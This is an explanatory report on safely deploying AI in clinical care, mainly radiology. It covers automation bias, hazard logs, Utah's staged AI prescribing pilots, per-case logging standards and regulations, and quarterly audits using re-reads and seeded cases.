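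Replacing the first reader with AI changes the second reader's job. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, radiologists checked first opinions from either a colleague or commercial software, on mammograms from 220 women, 95 of whom had cancer. The odds that they would overturn a wrong opinion were about twice as high when it came from the software, so automation bias is not inevitable when people check a machine. But the software also raised more false alarms than the human first readers, and the second readers did not remove them all. In a normal screening population, an estimated 20.8% of women would be recalled with AI reading first and 16.8% with a human, a difference of 40 in every 1,000. Both rates are far above those of the London services described earlier, probably because the test conditions made the radiologists more suspicious.

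A second reading of all 6,000 X-rays would double the work to 600 hours. The department could instead do one only when the first reader changed from "abnormal" to "normal" after seeing the AI's suggestion. If that happened in 2% of cases, the second readings would take 6 hours a month. They would not catch errors that the reader and the AI made independently.

### A complete hazard entry

The NHS safety standards require a hazard log, and the entry below shows how these choices fit into one. The test results are invented.

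| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | A clinician accepts wrong AI output. |
| Example | The AI labels a shadow as old scarring. The radiologist agrees, but the shadow is lung cancer. |
| Causes | The reader sees the suggestion before forming an opinion; sessions are too full; overriding takes longer than accepting; a long run of correct suggestions lowers vigilance. |
| Harm | Late diagnosis and possibly death. Severity: major. |
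| Likelihood before controls | High. In a test before launch, readers accepted 20 of 100 wrong suggestions. |
| Controls | The screen hides the suggestion until the reader records an opinion. No session exceeds 60 X-rays. Accepting and overriding take the same number of clicks. A second radiologist reads the X-ray if the first changes from "abnormal" to "normal". |
| Verification | Staff confirm after each update that the suggestion stays hidden. The manager checks session sizes weekly. The department places seeded cases, which have a known answer, in the normal workflow to see whether readers catch AI errors. |
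| Likelihood after controls | Medium. In a repeat of the test with new cases, readers accepted 8 of 100. |
| Owner | The clinical lead for radiology. The Clinical Safety Officer decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. |
| Reassess when | The software, threshold, screen or session limit changes, or readers accept more than 12% of the wrong suggestions in seeded cases. |

An entry that gives the cause as "human error" and the control as "training" would be weaker, because training can teach radiologists that the AI makes mistakes, but not which of the day's 60 suggestions is wrong, and it gives them no more time to find out. The Pakistani trial and the mammogram experiment in *Augmentation or erosion?* showed that neither training in AI nor long experience fully protects doctors from wrong suggestions.

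*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* provides some evidence on the other side. In its experiment with 20 trainee radiologists and written cases, a higher level of training was strongly protective, with an odds ratio of 0.09. But this was further training in radiology, which a short course can't provide. A hospital could put more senior readers on the rota, but that is a staffing control and carries staffing costs. A short course is still worth running because readers need to know how to withdraw a report.

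### Utah's acne pilot and the evidence for each stage

A hospital may want to start with full review and let the AI do more as evidence builds up, as in the staged authorisation proposed in the UK. Nolla Health began a one-year pilot of this kind in Utah in October 2026. Its software uses photographs of an adult's face and health information from the patient to choose a topical acne treatment from a pre-approved list. It must block or hand over patients who are pregnant or breastfeeding or have severe acne. Utah can waive only its own rules, and the law professor Sara Gerke, quoted in ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), asks whether the software is also a medical device that needed FDA review.

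News reports and the Utah office's *Frequently Asked Questions* describe the stages differently.

| Stage | News reports | The state's general model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A physician approves each prescription for the first 100 patients. | Two independent physicians approve every prescription. |
| 2 | The AI prescribes, and a physician reviews its decisions daily afterwards. | Physicians review the decisions weekly afterwards. |
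| 3 | A physician reviews a sample each week. | Physicians audit at least 10% each month. |

The end of the second stage is also unclear. ASCO AI in Oncology gives the stage 500 patients, and KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reports about 500 more after the first 100, but a reader could take the limit to be the 500th patient overall. The approved proposal attached to Nolla's agreement binds the company. A hospital should likewise keep a single version of its stages and give it to everyone who works under them.

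Some evidence should be collected before the software is used with patients. According to the Utah office's *Regulatory Relief Process*, applicants provide a working demonstration that the office can try to break and, for generative AI, a list of their test cases. This is the best time to test the rules that force a handoff, because real patients rarely trigger them. If 20 of the first 100 patients have a condition that should stop the software, and it catches all 20, the true miss rate could still be as high as 14% at 95% confidence. With 300 varied test cases and no misses, the upper limit falls to about 1%.

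Before the first stage can end, the state requires at least 95% agreement between physicians and the AI and no missed stops "across hundreds of cases". The first 100 patients can't provide hundreds of cases unless many of them get several prescriptions or the state counts earlier tests. One hundred cases are still enough to detect a large problem. If the true agreement rate were 90%, the AI would have about a 6% chance of matching physicians in at least 95 of 100 cases.

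The result depends on what counts as agreement. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the first physician agreed with 91% of the renewals that the software recommended. The rate was 97% when agreement from either the first or a second physician counted, so Doctronic would pass a 95% test only by the second definition. The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and the state has begun an independent review. Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its recommendations, but this rate means little unless the clinicians chose a treatment before seeing the AI's recommendation.

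A single agreement rate also counts trivial and dangerous disagreements equally. A physician might disagree because they prefer a different cream or because the software has prescribed tretinoin to a pregnant woman. For a pilot that renews psychiatric medicines, the Utah Department of Commerce requires more than 98% agreement on the first 250 requests and more than 99% on the next 1,000. The second threshold allows up to nine disagreements, all of which could be dangerous. A better condition for opening the second stage would be 95% agreement with physicians who had not seen the AI's choice, no unsafe prescriptions, and proof that a physician answers handoffs on time.

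The third stage should depend on how the patients fared. If 50 people enrolled each day, 500 would pass through the second stage in ten days, before anyone could tell whether the treatment had worked or irritated their skin. The specification should therefore require a minimum follow-up period, such as 12 weeks, as well as a number of patients. Nolla's weekly check-ins could supply the data, as long as someone also contacts the patients who stop replying.

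Changes to the software can invalidate evidence from an earlier stage. Doctronic's software declined to renew prescriptions in 28% of cases, and physicians considered 31% of those handoffs overly cautious, which is about 9% of all requests. Co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can tune the system to approve more. That would move the deferral point, so the affected cases should go back to the first stage. Utah has already made one of its rules more specific by requiring Doctronic to complete 250 prescriptions within each group of medicines before that group can advance. Previously, 250 in total were enough.

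The state also has a rule for returning approval to physicians. A company must report a severe adverse event within 24 hours, and physicians must then approve every prescription again. If the AI were issuing 200 prescriptions a day by then, and each took 3 minutes to review, the company would need 10 hours of physicians' time the next day. A hospital that writes a similar rule has to keep enough physician time available for these reviews after the AI has taken over the work.

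## What to record at each handoff

Suppose the department in the chest X-ray example reports a patient's X-ray as normal, and 14 months later the patient learns that they have lung cancer. Investigators need to know what the AI output, what the radiologist saw and when, and what the radiologist decided. The signed report gives only the decision, so the rest has to come from a log made at the time.

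### Why a signature is not enough

Hospital record systems keep the signature on a report to show who is responsible for it, and keep audit logs largely to show who has looked at a patient's record. *A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard called MedLog and points out that existing audit logs do not capture the use of AI models. An audit log might show that a radiologist opened an X-ray at 16:42 and signed the report a minute later, but not whether the AI's suggestion was on the screen. If the suggestion appeared in the supplier's own viewer, the hospital may have no record of it.

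The log has to hold the output that the clinician actually saw, because running the software again may not reproduce it. The supplier may have replaced that version, and a language model can answer the same question differently the second time. One MedLog pilot covered a San Diego hospital system that uses a language model to extract facts about sepsis care from patients' notes. Repeated runs on the same patient and question agreed 95.4% of the time on average, but only 88.4% when the question was about severe sepsis.

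### A filled-in record

The record below follows the specification for the chest X-ray department. It uses the invented case from the hazard entry, in which the AI labels a cancer as old scarring.

| Field | What to record | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Case | A reference to the patient and the examination | Examination 40817, 3 March |
| Software | Product, version and the threshold in force | Version 4.2.1, threshold 0.56% |
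| Input | A link to the exact images and data used, how old they are and what is missing | Two images taken that morning; no earlier X-ray found |
| Output | The score and any words or marks for the clinician | 4.2%; "old scarring, right upper lobe" |
| Trigger | The rule that caused the handoff | Score at or above the threshold |
| Handed over | When the case entered a named clinician's list | 09:12:40 |
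| Opened | When the clinician opened the images | 16:42:05 |
| First opinion | The clinician's view before seeing the AI's suggestion | 16:43:20, "abnormal, possible nodule" |
| Suggestion shown | When the AI's output appeared on the screen | 16:43:21 |
| Final decision | The clinician's view afterwards | 16:43:29, "normal, old scarring" |
| Reason | The reason for an override or a change of mind, or a note that the system did not ask | Not asked |
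| Workload | Cases waiting, place in the session, staff present and planned | 262 waiting; 55th X-ray of the session; two of three radiologists present |
| What followed | Second readings, withdrawn reports and later diagnoses | Second reading required but none took place; lung cancer diagnosed after 14 months |

If the hospital had only the signed report, it would probably conclude that the radiologist had missed the shadow, and might send them on a course about nodules. The log shows that the radiologist saw the shadow and dropped the finding eight seconds after the AI's suggestion appeared. That change should have triggered a second reading, but nobody did one. The hospital needs to fix that step and look at how it staffs the afternoon session.

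The separate times matter because a single field for the clinician's response can group different events together. In a Vietnamese intensive care unit, another of the MedLog pilots, researchers classed tetanus alerts as "handled" if they prompted the clinician to interact with the system and "ignored" if they did not. Clinicians were more likely to ignore alerts about the sickest patients. They might have had alert fatigue, been unsure what the alerts meant, or reasonably judged that the alerts added nothing to what they already knew. If the system had recorded both when each alert appeared and when someone opened it, the researchers could at least have separated the alerts nobody opened from those a clinician opened and dismissed.

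Short viewing times are better evidence than long ones. If the images were open for two seconds, nobody studied them, but if they were open for 75 seconds, the radiologist may have studied them or may have been on the phone. The hospital also has to synchronise the clocks on the reading screen and the AI server. If they were 30 seconds apart, the log in the example could put the suggestion before the first opinion.

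The record should include the age of the input data because a risk score can fall even when the patient has not improved. In Bern, the MedLog researchers logged software that warns of circulatory failure in intensive care. Among patients who deteriorated within the next eight hours, the average predicted risk fell from 0.18 to 0.01 as the time since their last laboratory measurement rose from under 2 hours to over 22 hours. The software had apparently learned to treat recent testing as a sign that doctors were worried. A doctor who saw only the falling score could have concluded that the patient was improving.

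The AI also needs to write a shorter record for every X-ray it reports alone, listing the case, software, input and output. Without these records, nobody can check whether it should have handed a case to a clinician. MedLog creates a record when the software starts to process a case and adds to it later, so even failed runs are recorded. This approach is worth copying, along with a rule that staff can add corrections but never overwrite an entry.

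### Logging duties in the EU and the UK

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their life. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system after sale and in use. The article lists minimum log contents for remote biometric identification, including who checked each match, but has no such list for medical AI. A product could probably comply by logging its inputs and scores without recording whether a radiologist opened the image, especially if the radiologist reads in another company's software.

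Article 19 requires the provider to keep these logs, and Article 26(6) requires the deployer to do the same. Both must keep them for a period that suits the intended purpose and for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, says otherwise. The postponement that Cuatrecasas describes covers all three articles, so they apply to AI in medical devices only from August 2028.

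Six months is too short a time to keep logs when the disease is cancer. The patient in the example learned of the disease after 14 months, and the Swedish screening trial counted cancers that appeared up to two years after a mammogram. A hospital that deleted its logs after six months would meet the minimum but have no logs to show the investigators. It would do better to keep the core record for as long as the patient's notes, which under the NHS's records code means at least eight years after the last contact for most adult hospital patients.

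The UK's clinical safety standards require a log of safety incidents but not a record of each handoff. But without a record for each case, a hospital that lists a second reading as a control will struggle to verify that the readings took place.

### The American rule on feedback

In the United States, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health IT (ONC) certifies electronic record software, and hospitals need certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes. The rule ONC adopted in 2024 requires certified software to let users give electronic feedback on some decision support. ONC's *9 Key Functionalities and Requirements of the New (b)(11) DSI Criterion* (2024) lists the minimum contents of a feedback record as the intervention, the action taken, any feedback, the user, the date and the location.

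That is a fair start on a handoff record, but the rule covers only "evidence-based" interventions, such as a reminder drawn from a clinical guideline. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) shows that this category excludes predictive tools, whose models learn relationships from training data. The rule therefore does not cover most of the AI that a hospital would want to log.

The feedback requirement appears to remain in force after ONC's latest revision, a deregulatory rule called HTI-5 that takes effect on 28 December 2026. In the proposed version, ONC (2025) only renumbered the paragraph. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) lists the decision-support requirements that the final version removed, and does not include feedback. A hospital that depends on the requirement should still check the amended text of section 170.315(b)(11).

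ONC had also proposed to drop its certification criteria for audit logs and for protecting them against tampering. It argued, at least for several of the other criteria it wanted to remove, that vendors would keep widely used functions anyway. The final rule was narrower and, according to Pennic, kept the basic privacy and security requirements. American hospitals can therefore still expect certified software to log who opened a record, but the certification rules do not require it to log what an AI tool displayed.

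### Standards that can carry the record

Hospitals can record most of these fields using two existing record types in FHIR, the main modern standard for exchanging health data. An AuditEvent records who did what to which data and when, so it can include the time a radiologist opened an X-ray. A Provenance record describes how a piece of data was produced, and can link the final report to the AI result and to the radiologist who signed the report.

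DICOM, the standard for medical images, can store the AI's findings as a structured report beside the X-ray, with the algorithm's name and version. The report can also record whether it has been verified, by whom and when. IHE, an organisation that publishes detailed specifications for using such standards together, has separate ones for storing and displaying AI results, managing AI tasks in imaging, keeping audit trails and synchronising clocks.

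Each of these standards has gaps in how it records deferral. An AuditEvent may show that a server sent the image to a workstation, but this doesn't prove that a person looked at it, because some viewers load the next few cases in advance. DICOM's verification mark shows only that someone signed off. None of the standards has an agreed field for the clinician's opinion before seeing the AI's, or for the queue and staffing at that moment. Hospitals can add their own fields, but if they add different ones, their logs are hard to compare.

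MedLog comes closest to a complete format. Its nine fields are the header (times and identifiers), the model, the user, the target (usually the patient), inputs, internal workings, outputs, outcomes and feedback. The MedLog paper describes how these fields map onto FHIR. MedLog has no dedicated fields for the first opinion or workload, so the department would have to add them.

### The dispute over monitoring staff

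A log that times radiologists to the second is a form of surveillance, and they have reasonable objections to it. A manager could use the times to rank them. A patient's lawyer could present an eight-second entry as proof of carelessness, even though the radiologist had already studied the image for over a minute. Clinicians might then protect themselves in ways that ruin the data. For example, if changing "abnormal" to "normal" looks bad, they might always record "uncertain" as their first opinion.

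The log can also protect clinicians. In the example, it shows that a colleague was absent, that 262 X-rays were waiting and that the hospital failed to arrange a second reading. Without the workload field, the same record would suggest that only the radiologist was at fault. This is the best argument for including the field, and staff representatives may want to insist on it.

The hospital can also limit who sees names. Routine reports can pool results by session or team, and named records can stay closed unless there is an incident or a serious concern about patient safety. The hospital should not promise that nobody else will see them, because a court or professional regulator may be able to order disclosure.

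A sensible agreement would let clinicians see their own figures and discuss them with a senior colleague, but would bar the use of those figures in decisions about pay or promotion. A complete ban on individual feedback would go too far, since Penda Health's results in Kenya improved after it gave clinicians such feedback.

The law also sets some limits on using these logs to monitor staff. The UK's data protection regulator expects employers to tell staff what they monitor and why, and to assess the effect on privacy first if the monitoring is likely to be high-risk. In the EU, a hospital that used AI to rate its radiologists from these logs would probably be operating a second high-risk system, because the AI Act's Annex III covers systems that evaluate workers' performance.

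### Patient data and storage

The log also contains health data, and more people may want access to it than to the patient's notes. Noori and colleagues recommend storing references to images and results instead of copies, and restricting access by role. The references work only while the hospital keeps the originals, so the log and the originals need the same retention period. Patients can usually ask for the data held about them, so staff should expect a patient to read the entry one day.

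The core record needs little storage. At 5 kilobytes each, records for 10,000 X-rays a month take up 50 megabytes, about as much as a few of the X-rays. Continuous monitoring produces far more data. The Bern system recalculated risks every five minutes and generated 223,840 records from 212 patients in 114 days, over 1,000 per patient. The Bern team stored pointers to data in the existing database.

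Noori and colleagues also suggest keeping full detail during pilots and after major updates, and only a sample at other times. Sampling suits bulky material such as a model's intermediate reasoning, but not the core record, because nobody knows in advance which patient will come to harm.

### Access to the supplier's logs

The AI Act requires each organisation to keep only the logs it controls. If the software runs on the supplier's servers, the hospital may have no duty to keep the logs and no way to read them. MedLog can work without the supplier's cooperation by recording requests and answers where the hospital's systems connect to the model. But if the radiologist reads images in the supplier's viewer, only the supplier can record when the suggestion appeared.

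A supplier may prefer that outsiders see little. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) describes a Medicare pilot in which companies use AI to assess requests for treatment and earn part of their fee from savings on denials. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests. Clinicians reviewed the rest and approved more than half of them, raising the overall approval rate to 84%. The share they approved on review cannot be calculated from the final decisions alone. The public learned of problems in the pilot through records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained by suing.

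Suppliers do have one good reason for caution. Detailed records of a model's internal workings can help an attacker copy it or work out whose data trained it. Investigators seldom need that material, so the contract can leave it with the supplier and still secure the rest:

> The supplier sends a record of every case, including those the AI reports alone, to the hospital's log within one minute, in a documented format and at no extra charge. Each record contains the software version, the threshold, the output and the time the output appeared on screen. The supplier keeps its own logs for eight years, provides any record within two working days of a request, and gives the hospital a complete copy before the contract ends. After a serious incident, it lets an independent investigator inspect the model's internal records. The supplier may not use data about individual staff for any other purpose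 without the hospital's written consent.

American hospitals should also record 31 facts about each predictive tool, including how its developer validated it and how well it performs. HTI-5 removes the requirement for certified software to provide them. ONC argued that there was no public evidence that any doctor, nurse or administrator used them. Some objectors replied that the facts were intended for hospitals' purchasing and safety teams, who need a statement of what the supplier promised to compare with the log. Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to write the 31 facts into the purchase contract and ask for them again with every update.

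## Auditing the handoffs and acting on the results

A deferral point works if the right cases reach a clinician and the clinician catches the AI's mistakes in them. The department in the chest X-ray example takes 10,000 X-rays a month. It hands 6,000 to radiologists and lets the AI report the other 4,000 alone. It could audit this arrangement every three months in six steps:

1. Confirm that the software version and threshold in use match the specification.
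2. Count the handoffs and check that each rule sent the cases it should have.
3. Re-read a random sample of the X-rays that the AI reported alone.
4. Test whether radiologists notice when the AI is wrong.
5. Compare the results between busy and quiet sessions and between groups of patients.
6. Decide what to change, using limits set before the audit.

The order matters because, if the live threshold is wrong, every later step measures a rule that nobody approved.

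### Checking the live threshold and counting handoffs

The auditor should read the threshold from the running system, because the file records only the intended value. Since October 2024, UK radiation rules have required hospitals to keep a list of software that helps interpret X-rays and similar images, with the current version of each. The rules don't require the list to include the threshold, so hospitals should add it.

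Even if the number matches, the scores may have changed. The Royal College of Radiologists (2026), in *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices*, describes a breast screening site that installed a routine upgrade on its mammography system. The AI had not changed, but it began flagging nearly half of all examinations for recall, three times as many as before, until the site recalibrated the threshold. In another example, the supplier updated software that measures lung nodules. In an audit using the same scans, the old and new versions disagreed on the number of nodules in 80% of cases. For about a fifth of patients, the difference in measured size was large enough to alter their follow-up.

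These faults need separate checks. Staff could detect a change in the AI by running it after each update on the same 100 old X-rays, many of them scoring close to 0.56%. This check would not have caught the mammography problem, because the AI would have scored the old images as before. The department has to track the share of new X-rays handed over to catch that kind of problem. With 500 X-rays a day and an expected share of 60%, chance alone would seldom take the figure outside 56% to 64%.

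The auditor can check category rules on every case. If hospital records show a 16-year-old among the patients whose X-rays the AI reported alone, the rule on under-18s has failed.

### Re-reading the cases nobody saw

Hospitals usually check radiology by comparing one reader's report with another's. Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026) point out in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* that this is impossible when no radiologist reads the image. They propose that radiologists report a random selection of the X-rays that the AI called normal. If the department mixes these into the ordinary list without a label, the AI's opinion can't sway the reader. Reporting these X-rays also gives radiologists practice in recognising a normal chest, a skill they could otherwise lose.

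Suppose auditors re-read 600 of the X-rays that the AI reported alone and find nothing it missed. If the AI were missing a finding in 0.5% of such X-rays, a sample of 600 would contain no misses only about 5% of the time. The auditors can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 0.5%. Dividing 3 by the sample size gives the same answer. One miss would raise the limit to about 0.8%, and two to about 1%.

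If 600 re-reads find no missed findings, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 0.5%, or 20 missed findings a month, while the department expected about 0.1%, or 4 a month. Lowering that upper limit to 0.1% would take 3,000 clean re-reads. At 3 minutes each, that is 150 hours, compared with 30 hours for 600. The department could instead combine its quarterly samples, as long as the software and the X-ray machines stay the same. The re-readers will also miss some findings.

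Edge Health's *Evaluating Pathways for AI Dermatology in Skin Cancer Detection* (2024), written for NHS England, addresses the same problem for DERM. In the evaluation's data, 99.8% of the lesions that DERM did not label as melanoma were not melanoma. Edge Health calculated that an audit would need 660 lesions to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 99%, and then simulated repeated audits of that size.

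| True figure falls from 99.8% to | Average days to detect, checking every 3 months | Every 4 months | Every 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 109 | 174 | 280 |
| 97% | 48 | 74 | 152 |
| 96% | 45 | 64 | 122 |

Only the first row is much use for planning. About 2.5% of the lesions were melanomas, so a hospital that discharged every patient unseen would score 97.5%, and the software in the other two rows scores lower.

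The result also depends on what the auditor compares the sample with. At the usual 99.8%, a sample of 660 would contain one or two missed melanomas, and a standard test for any decline from that level would raise the alarm at five. The simulation instead tested whether the figure was clearly below 99%, which would raise the alarm only at about 13. A hospital would get an earlier warning by comparing its results with the software's normal performance rather than with the minimum it would tolerate.

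### Why the override rate misleads

Many hospitals will find the override rate the easiest figure to collect. Suppose the AI is wrong in 300 of the 6,000 cases handed over in a month, and radiologists override it only when they catch an error.

| | AI errors | Caught | Not caught | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First month | 300 | 240 | 60 | 4% |
| Radiologists check less carefully | 300 | 180 | 120 | 3% |
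| The AI improves | 225 | 180 | 45 | 3% |

In the second row, clinicians catch a quarter fewer errors and twice as many reach patients, yet the override rate falls by only one percentage point. In the third row, the rate falls by the same amount because the software has improved. A manager who sees only the override rate cannot tell these two situations apart.

Radiologists also override correct output, and these overrides can hide the change completely. If they made 60 such overrides in the first month and 120 in the second, the override rate would be 5% in both months.

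NHS figures show that cancers may account for very little of the override rate. NIHR ARC KSS's *Evaluation of Deep Ensemble for the Recognition of Malignancy (DERM)* summarises a government-funded evaluation at four NHS sites, covering 9,649 patients between February 2022 and April 2023. Second readers overturned 754 (36%) of the discharges DERM proposed. Seven of those 754 cases turned out to be cancer, mostly low-risk basal cell carcinomas, and hospital dermatologists later discharged 307 of the others. If the second readers had missed all seven cancers, the override rate would have fallen by about a third of a percentage point.

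The Royal College of Radiologists suggests tracking how often the AI and radiologists disagree. In its example, disagreement about collapsed lungs rises from 3% to 8% over two audits, which prompts a review of the affected cases and closer monitoring. The department should investigate an unexplained fall in the same way, because radiologists may have started accepting whatever the software suggests.

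### Seeded cases

To measure checking directly, the auditor needs cases in which the AI is known to be wrong. The department could find them by re-reading cases that radiologists have already handled, but if the AI is wrong in 5% of these, finding 200 errors would take 4,000 re-reads and 200 hours. Seeded cases would take much less time. The department could slip in old X-rays that have a confirmed diagnosis and on which the AI made a real mistake, and radiologists could read 200 of them in 10 hours.

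With 200 seeded cases in each quarter, the audit has about an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 90% to 80%, at the usual 5% risk of a false alarm. With 50 in each quarter, the chance is about 30%. A small sample also makes fixed limits unreliable. The hazard log in the earlier example requires a reassessment if readers accept more than 12% of the wrong suggestions. A team whose true rate was 8% would exceed that limit by chance in about 2% of audits with 200 seeded cases, and in about 10% of audits with 50.

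Seeding raises serious ethical objections. A hospital must never alter the AI's output for a real patient to see whether the doctor notices, because that exposes the patient to a deliberate error. Even invented patients take up time. In the example, 200 seeded cases a quarter use about 1.4% of the available reading hours and make a long queue slightly longer. The department should still seed busy sessions, because it most needs to know how well people check when they are busy. A reasonable limit might be one seeded case per session, which the system withdraws if an emergency arrives.

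A seeded case could also affect a real patient's care. A radiologist who sees a collapsed lung may phone the ward straight away, and a false report could end up in a patient's notes. The system should reveal the test as soon as the radiologist signs the report or tries to contact anyone, and block the report from leaving the department. The old images must not identify patients, and the hospital has to establish whether data protection law allows it to use them for this purpose.

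Seeding also deceives staff. Telling radiologists that some cases are seeded, but not which ones, removes most of the deception. Airport security does much the same, with scanners that insert images of weapons into X-rays of real bags. Staff who know about the programme may check more carefully, which is good for patients but could inflate the results.

The department should not use these results to rank individuals. If ten radiologists share 200 seeded cases, each sees 20, and someone who catches 90% of errors on average has about a 13% chance of missing four or more. A radiologist who repeatedly misses errors still needs a private review and a larger test away from patients. The Royal College of Radiologists recommends offline training in which staff practise overriding wrong results. Such training can't replace live seeding, because people know they are being watched and have no queue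 waiting, but it carries none of the risks above. A hospital that rejects live seeding could use offline tests, but it would learn little about the effect of workload.

### Busy sessions, patient groups and sites

An average catch rate of 85% could mean 90% in quiet sessions and 80% in busy ones. Detecting that difference takes about 200 seeded cases in each type of session, so the department would need two quarters' results. It should define "busy" beforehand, for example as more than 50 X-rays in a session, so that it doesn't choose the cut-off that gives the most interesting result.

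The DERM data analysed by Edge Health show why hospitals should also examine each site's results separately. Among 33,693 lesions from ten NHS skin cancer services, the software failed to send 40 melanomas to a dermatologist. University Hospitals Birmingham had about a third of the lesions but 23 of these melanomas, nearly three times the rate at the other services. Chance would not easily explain the difference. The analysts could not identify the cause, though Birmingham's referrals of difficult cases from other hospitals may have contributed. At Birmingham, 99.7% of negative results were correct, compared with 99.8% overall, so anyone reading only those percentages would probably have seen nothing unusual.

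Finding no missed cancers in a small group of patients doesn't show that the software is as safe for them as for others. DERM missed no melanomas among 976 lesions on the two darkest of the six skin types, but the true miss rate among its negative results could still have been as high as 0.6%, against about 0.2% for lighter skin. The same limit applies to new versions of the software, since the analysis included only 586 lesions from the latest one.

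One hospital may need years to collect enough cases from a small patient group. The Royal College of Radiologists runs a registry of AI tools that lets hospitals find others using the same product and compare audits. Pooling the results helps only if the hospitals count errors the same way. They should also keep each site's results separate, because the combined total would hide a problem like Birmingham's.

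### What hospitals do in practice

Edge Health interviewed three NHS providers that used DERM, and each audited it differently. At one, dermatologists examined the images of all benign lesions. Another reviewed a proportion of benign and malignant cases, and the third planned to text patients six months after discharge to ask whether they had any concerns. At the time, dermatologists under contract to Skin Analytics did the routine second reads, so hospitals that wanted a check independent of the supplier had to add their own.

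Six months may be too soon to find missed cancers. The same report identified 24 lesions for which patients returned, on average 16 months after DERM had assessed the lesion and a dermatologist had discharged the patient. The lesions included one melanoma and four squamous cell carcinomas, although some may have changed since the first visit. The four-site evaluation found no evidence of wrong discharges by second readers, but it looked only for patients who returned within six months.

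Missing outcomes are another weakness. NICE notes that Skin Analytics had data on 85,955 lesions assessed between April 2020 and November 2023, but only 27,747 came from hospital services using a recent version and had the final outcomes needed to calculate sensitivity. If patients with missed cancers were less likely to have a recorded outcome, the published sensitivity would be too high. An audit report should state how many cases had no outcome and why.

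Monitoring seems to be at an early stage elsewhere too. The Mayo Clinic in the United States has put 17 of its own algorithms into radiology practice since 2019. In *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026), its team describes a recent increase in monitoring and notes that few others have published practical experience. Ten of the participants in *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*, an interview study, were not monitoring AI, mostly because their projects were still being tested. A fairly common method was to compare the AI's results with radiologists' reports. This is not possible for X-rays that the AI reports alone, and where the radiologist saw the AI's suggestion first, agreement may reflect automation bias.

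### A ladder of responses

The department should agree on how it will respond to audit results before it sees them. After a bad result, the supplier and managers who have already counted the savings may prefer to explain it away. The limits below are illustrative.

| Response | When to use it | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Add staff | Radiologists catch fewer seeded errors in busy sessions, or the queue passes its limit | 60 more hours a month, to allow 3 minutes for each of the 6,000 handoffs |
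| Hand over fewer or different cases | Errors cluster in one patient group or machine, or there are too few staff for the present number of handoffs | A new rule and a fresh hazard assessment |
| Restore double reading | Radiologists still accept more than 12% of seeded errors after the earlier changes, or re-reading finds three or more misses in 600 | 300 hours a month to read the handoffs twice, or 200 to check the AI's own reports |
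| Suspend the AI | The version or threshold is wrong and nobody can correct it that day, or the department can't staff the double reading it needs | Radiologists for all 500 X-rays a day |

If the AI's true miss rate were the expected 0.1%, a sample of 600 would contain three or more misses in only about 2% of audits. A single miss is not enough reason to restore double reading, but someone should still find out why it happened.

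Handing over fewer cases can reduce total misses when radiologists are overloaded, as the earlier calculation showed. It also leaves more X-rays unread by a radiologist, so the department should try it only if it already has results from seeded cases in busy sessions and will re-read a larger sample afterwards.

Changing which cases go to clinicians is often better than turning the tool off. In an illustrative case from the Royal College of Radiologists, software moved urgent head scans up the queue but was not designed for children. A radiographer noticed an abnormality on a child's scan but did not report it, assuming that the software would. The child's bleed went unreported for several hours. The department kept the software for adults and set its system to send every child's head scan to the top of the list.

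The department does not have to work through the responses in order. A wrong threshold might justify suspension within the hour, while a slow decline in checking might need only another radiologist on Friday afternoons. Double reading uses the same scarce staff as other work, and it will add little if the second readers are as rushed as the first. Edge Health suggests matching the response to the size of the decline, by reviewing more past cases, sampling more often, or temporarily bringing back the second read of every lesion.

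Changing the rule protects only future patients. If the audit finds that the AI misses nodules on images from a new X-ray machine, radiologists also need to re-read all the X-rays from that machine that were reported as normal. With 400 of these a month, three months' worth would take 60 hours at three minutes each.

National bodies can also act. According to NICE's *Evidence generation plan for artificial intelligence (AI) technologies*, NICE may withdraw its guidance on DERM if the company does not meet the monitoring conditions. Withdrawal would remove the recommendation but would not by itself switch off the software.

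### Who may move the threshold

A hospital can usually send more cases to clinicians without asking a regulator, but letting the AI decide more cases can take the product outside its authorised use. The specification in the earlier example lets the medical director raise the threshold for up to seven days. That clause is safe only if the supplier's instructions allow a range of thresholds and the director stays within it.

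In the United States, a manufacturer generally needs a new FDA submission for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. But if the FDA has reviewed a predetermined change control plan with the original application, the manufacturer can make the changes the plan covers without a new submission for each (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025). The FDA asks that the plan describe the changes and the methods for developing and testing them, and assess their impact (*Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, 2025).

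In the 2024 text of that guidance, the FDA gives a hypothetical example close to a threshold change, in which the maker of an intensive care alarm wants fewer false alarms. The maker may retrain the software without a new submission if the plan covers this and the alarm still detects deteriorating patients as well as before, within a margin set in advance. If the new version can also predict deterioration before it starts, and the maker wants to advertise this, the maker needs a new submission. A plan could presumably cover a threshold in the same way by stating how far it may move and which tests the new setting must pass.

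A plan can allow different settings at different hospitals if it describes the local conditions that justify them. The plan belongs to the manufacturer, though, and does not authorise a hospital to make its own changes. The guidance also lists questions a buyer could ask the supplier, including whether users can decline an update and whether there are criteria for returning to the previous version.

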